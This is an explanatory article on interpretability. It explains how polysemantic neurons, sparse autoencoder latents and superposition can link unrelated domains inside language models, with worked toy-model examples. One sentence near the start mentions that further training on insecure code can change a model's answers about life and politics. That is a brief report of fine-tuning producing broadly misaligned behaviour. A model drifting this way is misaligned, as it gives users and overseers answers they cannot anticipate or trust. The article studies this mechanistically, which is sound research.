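# Polysemantic features as an explanation for unexpected links between unrelated domains in neural networks

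## What is a polysemantic feature?

A polysemantic feature is a component of a neural network's internal activity that responds to several apparently unrelated things. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has a component that an automatic procedure labelled "references to coffee". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt found that it also responds to the word "coffin".

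Polysemantic features may explain why neural networks sometimes connect unrelated subjects. For example, a decimal number can activate units associated with Bible verses, and further training on insecure code can change a model's answers about life and politics. If a single feature responds to both subjects, activating or altering it for one will also affect the other. This explanation depends on a particular account of how networks store information.

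### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, a layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers form a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, which also contains countless other directions, each a weighted combination of neurons.

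A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or Arabic script in a text. Most researchers assume that every feature has its own direction. Under this assumption, as described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), two features with strengths a₁ and a₂ and directions w₁ and w₂ give the activation vector a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Detecting Arabic script may take a complicated computation; only the way detected features combine into the activation vector has to be a plain sum. The best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The assumption seems to hold in many cases, but not all.

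Cosine similarity measures how far two directions overlap. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result runs from 1 for identical directions through 0 for directions at right angles to −1 for opposite ones. In a layer of two neurons, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If only the feature along (1, 0) is active, a later layer that reads along (0.6, 0.8) still picks up 60 per cent of its strength. Real networks are thought to tolerate much smaller overlaps of this sort in order to hold more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

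A feature's direction need not match a single neuron. Features are more likely to line up with the axes where the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. Nothing favors this alignment in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, and Elhage and colleagues generally avoid calling its coordinates "neurons".

### From neurons to latents

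InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether these might share some subtle property. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers, cat eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element to explain the combination. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a serious obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 different relationships.

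Language models also contain polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in modern language models are polysemantic, although the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning.

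The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. An entry of the dictionary is called a latent. The SAE has two parts. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes how active each latent i is for an activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

It subtracts a fixed baseline b_d and multiplies the remainder by the matrix Wₑ, whose rows act as templates, one for each latent. It then adds an offset bₑ. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent whose template matches poorly stays silent. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

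x ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) sets how much of it goes into the sum. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and so drives most of them to zero on any given input. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because a dictionary larger than the layer could otherwise copy each dimension into its own latent and leave the rest empty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly connects the method to sparse dictionary learning, the mathematical name for the general task. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and 8 billion activation samples.

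A latent survives training because it helps reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty. Neither part of the training objective measures meaning or what the original network does next, so two unrelated features can in principle share a latent if the resulting loss is low enough. Bricken and colleagues did not think their latents were entirely free of such mixtures.

### How latents get their labels

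A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents per layer is too large for people to read, so a language model describes the latents. In the procedure Ronge and colleagues describe, the language model reads passages that activate a latent, usually those that activate it most strongly, and writes a short description. It then uses this description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the descriptions for the Llama dictionaries in their study.

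A label obtained this way is a hypothesis, partly because strong activations are not typical ones. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of their training tokens. Where the latent's activation exceeded 5, 98 per cent of the tokens were Arabic. Where it was barely active, only 25 per cent were, and a labeller that saw only the strongest activations would have missed the non-Arabic tokens that made up the other three quarters. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of later work on a much larger model, raises the same concern about a latent known as the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", which is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations usually affect the output less, so mislabelling them matters less, but a second meaning can easily go unnoticed among them.

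Some labels are more clearly wrong. Ronge and colleagues found a Llama latent, supposedly about climate change, that fires on more than 96 per cent of all tokens. Even an accurate description of what activates a latent doesn't establish how the latent affects the output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats a latent as having meaning only through the causal chains it takes part in, from input to output. On that view, the standard labels describe the first part of the chain, and anything they imply about the rest is a guess.

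### An awkward term

Olah and colleagues used "feature" for any single number that a network computes from its input, including neurons. Their glossary therefore lists the cat-and-car neuron as a polysemantic feature and contrasts it with a pure feature. Elhage and colleagues later used the word more narrowly, so that "cat" and "car" are features but "cat plus car" is a mixture of features. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. In this usage, features are pure and only neurons are polysemantic, so "polysemantic feature" is nearly a contradiction.

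The phrase came back with SAEs, because researchers began to call the dictionary entries "features" too, and an entry can be mixed. Its useful meaning is a learned unit, either a neuron or a latent, that mixes several features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) applies the adjective more broadly, to an entire activation vector, such as one that combines "muddy footprint" with "broken window" as a model prepares to predict "burglary". Activations routinely carry several features at once, and these can keep separate directions. The difficulty arises when one unit responds to both "muddy footprint" and "broken window".

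Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of input, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only the first kind, the model predicts that case perfectly and spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always spreads its prediction evenly over two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds, even though the model has no overlapping directions.

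### Mixtures, word senses and abstractions

A unit that responds in two domains may be an accidental mixture, or it may respond to a word with several senses or to an abstract concept that applies in both domains. These three cases can look much the same in a list of the texts that activate the unit.

The cat-and-car neuron is the standard example of an accidental mixture. As far as anyone can tell, cats and car fronts have nothing in common that would explain the pairing, which reflects only how the network stored them.

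A feature can look like a mixture of unrelated concepts because it tracks a single word with several meanings. Ronge and colleagues examined a Llama latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which also fires on "exposure" in a passage about photography. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried to measure how often this explains apparent mixtures. They took 407 ambiguous words and compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

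Ait Hou and Hwa found the same problem in SAEs for two small models. Depending on the layer, between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active on these words responded alike to both senses. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large barely changed the proportion, which is evidence against a simple shortage of room as the cause. But word form does not fully explain polysemanticity. When they corrected the scores of GPT-2's neurons for word form, using a method they call conservative, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic. Their main example is also doubtful. It is a latent labelled as intensifying adjectives and adverbs that fires alike on both senses of 232 words, but also fires on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A latent active that often hardly identifies a word form, and it may be better evidence of a bad label.

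The latent that fires on coffee and coffins is closer to this group than to the cat-and-car neuron, since the two words share the token "coff". It responds fairly consistently to spelling but mixes two meanings, so anything that acts on it can still affect both subjects.

When a feature represents an abstract concept, the domains it links really are related. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The network first detects the two orientations separately and then combines them. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who reported latents in a large language model that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. If training on faulty code strengthened such a latent and the model then talked differently about security, the cause would be a meaning shared by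 the code and the discussion, which the network had correctly learned.

Telling whether a unit represents one abstract concept or a mixture of unrelated ones is harder than the examples suggest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines polysemanticity as a neuron being associated with several unrelated concepts, and treats hierarchical concepts as nested sets. Applying this definition requires deciding which concepts count as unrelated. A larger dictionary does not settle the matter, because it also splits coherent latents. For example, a single "San Francisco" latent in an SAE with one million entries became two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. People can also overlook a property that the inputs share, so any judgment that a unit is an accidental mixture is provisional. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled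 by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, until they recognised this as a cue for the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

Of the three, only the accidental mixture is a accidental result of how the network stores information, and it is the kind this explanation relies on. The explanation is that networks link unrelated domains because one learned unit responds to a surface pattern in one domain and a concept in another, so an input or training step that changes the unit for one domain also changes it for the other. This requires that such units exist in real networks, and that a change in the unit caused by one domain alters what the network does in the other. The most demanding requirement is that these units are the main route between the domains, since a shared meaning or a path that bypasses the unit may also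 connect them.

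## Why do networks store unrelated features in overlapping directions?

The standard explanation is that a network has more useful features to represent than a layer has dimensions. Because most of those features are rarely present, letting their directions overlap causes fewer errors than leaving some of them out. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to analyse completely, and most later accounts of polysemanticity extend or dispute their model.

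### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The model then rebuilds the list from h with the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared error between x and x′, giving more weight to errors on more important features.

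The matrix WᵀW has one row and one column for each feature, and its entry for features i and j is Wᵢ · Wⱼ. Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is feature i's own signal. The sum over the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW is interference, the amount by which the other active features falsely raise or lower the reading of feature i.

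Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. The loss of a purely linear version is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing another feature lowers the first sum, but any overlap raises the second, whatever its sign. The best linear model gives the m most important features directions at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, and an input in which one feature is fully active, the second sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones too.

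In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only one is active, the model reads it correctly because the ReLU sets the other's negative reading to zero. If both are equally active, they cancel and the model misses both. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. Leaving one feature out gives an average squared error of about p, while sharing the dimension gives 2p². At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sparsity favors overlap because the error from omission falls in proportion to p, while the error from collisions falls with p². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast in terms of variance. As the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas any linear readout misses at least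 half of each.

Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually active, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues compared the abrupt changes between these arrangements to phase changes in physics, but said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

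### A worked example: the pentagon

Call the five features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and give each a direction of length one. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the interference between neighbours. The readings are then as follows, for features that are fully active:

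| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the model identifies it correctly, but the bias reduces its reading from 1 to 0.69. Trained models compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the reading returns to 1.

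The model fails in the last row because A and C lie on either side of B. B receives 0.31 from each and is still at 0.31 after the bias. A and C also interfere with each other at −0.81, which leaves each with 0.19 of its own signal, and the bias removes that too. The model therefore detects B, which is absent, instead of A and C. Longer directions don't help, since they enlarge the false reading in the same proportion.

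Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2.3 per cent contain two or more. If each is active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain two or more, so the pentagon is a poor way to store them.

### Overlap in thousands of dimensions

Five features arranged in a pentagon overlap heavily because they share only two dimensions. Layers of language models have thousands of dimensions, where even random directions are nearly at right angles. Take two random directions of length one, and choose the axes so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). Their cosine similarity is then the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine similarity is therefore about 1/√d, which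 is 0.71 for d = 2 but only 0.016 for d = 4,096. Elhage and colleagues point to the related mathematical result that the number of directions that can fit into a space with all their overlaps below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with its dimension.

Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 other features are fully active and their directions are random, their combined interference on a given feature is typically √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A network can filter out this much interference if real signals are clearly stronger, but the width it needs depends on how the features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation, which looks for a small set of features that accounts for the activations, can work with a width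 roughly proportional to that number.

Chance overlap therefore links any two particular features only weakly. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a fully active feature typically changes the reading of another by less than 2 per cent of its own strength. Even among a million random directions, the one closest to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with it. A much larger overlap in such a layer needs a cause other than chance.

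### How co-occurrence shapes the arrangement

Which features overlap depends partly on which ones occur together. In the toy model, features that always occur together take directions at right angles if there is room, so that they don't interfere with each other. With less room, they point in similar directions. With even less, the model merges features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and can no longer distinguish them. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features within each set always occurred together. The features within each set took directions at right angles to one another, so the overlaps were between features from different sets, which were the least related.

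Real text can produce the opposite result, with words that often appear together receiving similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* when they trained the same kind of model to compress and rebuild records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. "December" raised the model's reading of "Christmas", which usually helped because a passage containing one is more likely to contain the other. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, since January appears more often with December and February than with August.

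Interference between overlapping features can provide much of the signal used to reconstruct a word. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real passages, because the band members' surnames and other related words added to the signal for "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained the word. In similar passages without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU usually suppressed the false signal.

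Prieto and colleagues trace this overlap to a few broad patterns of co-occurrence that account for much of the variation in real text. A model that stores d features separately needs squared weights that add up to about d. If it instead stores m shared patterns and reads the features from those, the total is only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the second option. Clusters of related words were clear in a model with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but adding weight decay to the larger model brought them back.

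Overlaps of this kind reflect the data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls their effect structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference, which does not reflect the data. Only the incidental kind would produce accidental mixtures.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAE latents also mix features that are often active at the same time, whether or not those features are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each active half the time are both active on a quarter of inputs. A latent that mixes them may reflect only how the SAE compressed the activations, and the network itself may represent the two features separately.

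### Mixtures without a shortage of dimensions

Polysemanticity doesn't require overlapping directions, as the earlier example of the on-off neuron showed. It also arises when two features have directions at right angles to each other, each halfway between the axes of two neurons, because both neurons then respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether directions overlap and whether the features can still be read, not by how single neurons behave.

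Chance at the start of training can have a lasting effect on which neuron represents a feature. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) studied a model similar to the toy model but with enough neurons to give every feature its own. The model had an L1 penalty on its activations and was trained on inputs with one active feature at a time. Each feature begins with small random weights on all neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

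Two features sometimes start training with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron soon stops representing one or both of them. If the signs are opposite, the neuron represents one feature with positive values and the other with negative values. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference, so training does not push the features onto separate neurons.

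With n features and m neurons, a given pair of features starts on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) collisions are expected. About half of these have opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the expected number is 25, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Widening the layer reduces the number of polysemantic neurons slowly, because collisions remain likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. Lecomte and colleagues found that the counts in their experiments followed this pattern closely.

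It is less certain that the same process matters in large models. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in practice, and they have not determined what share of real polysemanticity arises this way. A reader commenting on their report objected that two features were never active together in the training data, so sharing a neuron could do no harm, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features co-occurred often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur, but agreed that the effect needed testing. If they are right, the process favours the unrelated pairs that would produce surprising links.

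Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply the mathematics of storing and transmitting messages to the problem. Codes that must survive noise usually spread each message over many symbols, so that an error in one symbol does little damage. Each symbol then depends on many parts of the message. For example, a check digit may combine all the other digits of an account number and mean nothing by itself. If a network used a similar code, its individual neurons would look polysemantic even if the whole layer represented every feature unambiguously. Mixing features would then be useful in itself because it would protect against noise, and a wider layer would not necessarily reduce the mixing.

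### Doubts about superposition

Some researchers question how much superposition explains in real networks. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue that the signs of individual coordinates in a language model reveal which concepts are present, without any search for overlapping directions. They retrained the toy model with 5 dimensions and with 20. In the wider model, the average overlap between stored features, ignoring sign, fell from about 0.33 to 0.05–0.07, and the number of features sharing each dimension fell from 3.2–4.1 to 2.2–2.5. The coordinates' signs also became almost independent of each other, close to what Nalagatla and colleagues measured in real transformers. They concluded that overlap depends on how tight the bottleneck is, rather than being a fixed property of the architecture.

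The experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than this suggests. Nalagatla and colleagues used a single random seed and state that their results do not refute superposition. The wider models still stored 41 to 46 features in 20 dimensions. They also had no less need to share dimensions, since their input contained 5 features per dimension at one level of sparsity and 10 at another, compared with 4 and 8 in the narrow model. Under the 1/√d rule, overlaps should be smaller in the wider models simply because they have more dimensions. The near-independence of the signs is not decisive, since it also appeared in toy models that were clearly in superposition.

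A more serious objection is that superposition alone does not explain how the directions are arranged. According to Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, if superposition were a complete account, it would be enough to list the features and say when each is active. Any nearly perpendicular arrangement would then work, perhaps with some adjustment for correlations. Yet in language models the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show detailed groupings by meaning. If directions overlapped only for lack of space, their positions would carry little such information. Apollo Research considers three possible outcomes: a collection of separate explanations for different cases, a theory of geometry added to superposition, or a new theory that replaces it.

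The work on co-occurrence partly supports the second possibility, because it produces an ordered circle of months in a model that uses superposition. But it does not account for every meaningful arrangement. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no pair of cities appeared more than once. The network's internal directions still contained a map, because the task required coordinates. They found a circle similar to that of the months in a network trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock. In both cases the geometry came from quantities the network used in its calculations, and it would have been there without superposition.

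### Which features should overlap?

If features overlap mainly because the network lacks room for them, overlap should be most common among rare features that seldom occur together. In the pentagon, the other features move away from a feature that becomes more frequent and closer to one that becomes rarer. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that features of similar importance are more likely to share dimensions. Meaning plays no direct part in this account, so two rare subjects that never appear in the same text are good candidates for overlap, even if they are unrelated. In a wide layer, however, most of these overlaps should be very small.

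If co-occurrence explains the overlaps, features that belong to the same contexts, such as "December" and "Christmas", should overlap more, and separately trained models should develop similar overlaps if they learn from similar text. If polysemanticity is incidental, the overlapping pairs should instead change with the random starting weights, and the two features in a pair should often have opposite signs on a shared neuron. Comparing models trained from different starting points would help to separate these two accounts, though an overlap that recurred could also come from a shared task, as with the map of cities. If the coding account is right, each feature should be spread over many neurons, so losing any one neuron would slightly affect many features but seriously affect few.

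Limited room in the network or an accident of training explains a strong link between two unrelated subjects more easily than co-occurrence does. Both make overlap more likely between features that rarely appear together, and training has the fewest chances to correct interference between those features. If A and C never appeared in the same input, training would not have taught the model to avoid the false reading of B. The error could stay hidden until a prompt combined A and C, or until fine-tuning aimed at one feature also strengthened another that overlapped with it (gradient spillover).

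## How can an effect cross from one domain to another inside a network?

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so an effect can cross from one domain to another only through the activations. For example, a decimal number could activate a unit that adds a direction to the activations, and later layers could respond to that direction as they would to a Bible verse.

A neuron takes part in this process directly, but a latent does not, because it belongs to the SAE and the model runs without the SAE. The phrase "a latent writes a direction" is shorthand for the model's activations containing a component along that direction, whose size the SAE estimates. Later layers respond to that component regardless of what produced it.

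### From activation to output

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each token t has an output direction uₜ, and its logit measures how far the final activations point that way. A latent with activation a and write direction d therefore changes the logit directly by

Δlogitₜ = a (d · uₜ)

In an invented example, a latent fires on a decimal number with activation 2, and its write direction has an overlap of 0.5 with the output direction for "verse", so it adds 1 to the logit of "verse". Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, this multiplies the odds of "verse" by e, or about 2.7, if the other logits stay the same. A probability of 1 per cent would rise to 2.7 per cent, and a probability of 50 per cent would rise to 73 per cent. However, an overlap of 0.5 is very large. Random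 directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of 0.016, and with that overlap the same activation would multiply the odds by only 1.03.

The formula is exact except for a final normalisation step, which rescales the result (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*). Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how well the formula predicts real effects. They chose latents whose write directions favour a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen", and set each latent to zero on the prompt that activated it most. The logit of the latent's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For control latents with write directions of similar length, the change was at most about 0.13. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the effect grows with activation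 and the chosen latents were at their peak, while the controls only had to be active.

Most of what a unit writes reaches the output through later layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula for this case, using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. One transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a connection weight. The weight adds up the overlaps between what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads, along every linear path between them. The later feature becomes active only if the contributions from all sources add up to more than its threshold.

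In a second invented example, a unit for decimal numbers has an activation of 5 and an overlap of 0.2 with a Bible unit's input direction. The Bible unit receives 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it stays inactive. If an old-fashioned phrase elsewhere in the prompt adds 0.6, the total is 1.6 and the Bible unit activates. Neither source is enough alone, so an experiment that used only plain decimal numbers would miss the link.

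Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a threshold of this kind in a one-layer model. One of its transcoder features responds strongly to new lines in computer code. Other whitespace tokens bring in about as much evidence from the surrounding code as new lines do, but they also have strongly negative direct weights to the feature, so they need much more evidence from the context to activate it and usually don't activate it.

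Attention layers move information between tokens, and a unit can change which tokens the model attends to. Both formulas leave out this route. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so their method does not explain such effects. Liu and Deng found latents that strongly redirect attention in the next layer, including some that favour no recognisable output token. A decimal number could therefore make a model attend to a Bible reference earlier in the prompt without directly promoting any biblical word.

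### The trigger side and the effect side

In an SAE, the encoder determines what activates a latent, and the decoder determines what the latent writes. Training does not require their directions to match. Liu and Deng measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, it averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. It was considerably lower in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

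A word's spelling can activate a latent that promotes tokens related only by meaning. If a latent activated on both "coffee" and "coffin" but promoted only "espresso", "roast" and "café", the word "coffin" would make the model slightly more likely to mention drinks. The latent would look coherent to someone who saw only the tokens it promotes. The link would also run in only one direction, because the latent would not make text about coffee more likely to mention funerals.

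In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored the input and output sides of latents separately in two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a latent's strongest trigger tokens that are also tokens its decoder promotes. The output score measures how much turning up the latent boosts those promoted tokens in the model's output. Latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and almost no output score, while those in late layers showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both.

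One early latent responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Turning it up moderately had no recognisable effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late latent promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero. With the right amount of steering, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

A latent's trigger and output tokens can differ without linking different domains. For example, a latent that fires on "long, blonde" and promotes "hair" would stay on one subject.

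### What the domains share

The domains can share a latent, part of a direction or a neuron. An ablation removes something different in each case.

#### One latent with two triggers

Here the encoder responds to both decimal numbers and Bible verses, and the latent writes the same direction in either case. Both domains therefore produce whatever effects follow from the latent's activation. This component alone doesn't give later layers the information to distinguish the two triggers, but other active latents may.

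Ablating the latent removes the unwanted biblical component on a prompt about decimal numbers, but it also removes a contribution that the model may need on a prompt about Bible verses. Liu and Deng point out that setting a latent to zero tests only its effects. The encoder would still respond to both triggers, so the ablation doesn't show why the latent fired.

#### Two latents with overlapping directions

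In this arrangement, each domain has its own latent, and the domains share only part of a direction. When the latent for decimal numbers has activation a_A, it writes a_A d_A. A later component detects Bible verses by reading along r_B, so it gets a false reading of a_A (d_A · r_B) even if the Bible latent is inactive.

Ablating the decimal latent removes the false reading, but also the latent's information about decimal numbers. Ablating the inactive Bible latent removes nothing, so a researcher who tried only that could wrongly conclude that no effect had crossed between the domains. A more precise intervention would remove only the part of d_A that lies along r_B.

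Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested overlapping latents in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They picked pairs of latents with unrelated labels, steered the model along one latent's direction and measured whether its predicted next tokens moved towards the other latent's subject. The predictions did move that way, and moved further for pairs with a higher cosine similarity, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

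Ordinary text gave a less consistent result. Gong and colleagues placed passages that activate an overlapping latent before a prompt. In GPT-2 Small, location words rose into the 30 most likely next tokens in 18.4 per cent of trials, against 16.4 per cent for a random baseline. Numbers did so in 30.3 per cent of trials, below the baseline of 34.7 per cent. The measure is imperfect because a latent's subject is defined by the tokens that activate it, which may differ from the tokens it promotes.

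#### One neuron with weight in both domains

Sharing a neuron is not enough to make one domain affect another. For example, two features can use the same two neurons, with A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71). When A is fully active, the reading of B is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, because the two neurons' contributions cancel.

Ablating the second neuron destroys this balance. The activations become (0.71, 0), and the readings of A and B are both 0.5. The ablation has halved the reading of A and created a false reading of B. In general, ablating a neuron removes its contribution to every feature that uses it, so a change in both domains shows only that both used the neuron.

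Amplifying a neuron can also be misleading about its ordinary contribution, because it shows what the neuron could do at unusually high activity. Silencing the neuron is closer to a test of that contribution. Gong and colleagues found neurons connected to more than 500 groups of latents. Amplifying these neurons often had a very large effect on the output, but silencing them had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections.

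### Where the route fails

Many false readings are too small to pass a threshold, and later layers may weaken others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the activations in an early layer of six language models and measured the resulting change near the end of each model. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau.

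They also compared rotations towards likely feature directions, such as gender or wealth, with rotations towards mixtures of two such directions. Rotations towards mixtures had to be larger to have the same effect, as expected if the network suppresses scattered interference but preserves genuine features. They described the difference with an exponent p, which would be 2 if feature directions had no special status, and found values of about 2.3. At that value, a rotation towards an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be only about 5 per cent larger than a rotation towards either one alone (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p)). The result is consistent with error correction but doesn't establish it, because nobody knows the models' true features.

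*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when a model's activations are moved gradually from those of one prompt to those of another, the output barely changes for most of the way, then changes sharply at a boundary. These boundaries are sharper with longer training and in larger models. Interference that has almost no effect in the middle of a stable region could therefore have a large effect on a prompt whose activations are already close to a boundary.

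Later layers can also cancel part of what an earlier layer wrote. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one then adds −0.7x. The direct formula predicts an effect of x, but the total effect is 0.3x. With this much cancellation, the latent in the first invented example would multiply the odds of "verse" by 1.35 instead of 2.7.

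Compensation that begins only after an ablation can hide an existing link, whereas cancellation in the intact network weakens the link. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its contribution. The disabled layer may have mattered in the intact network, even if the output hardly changed without it.

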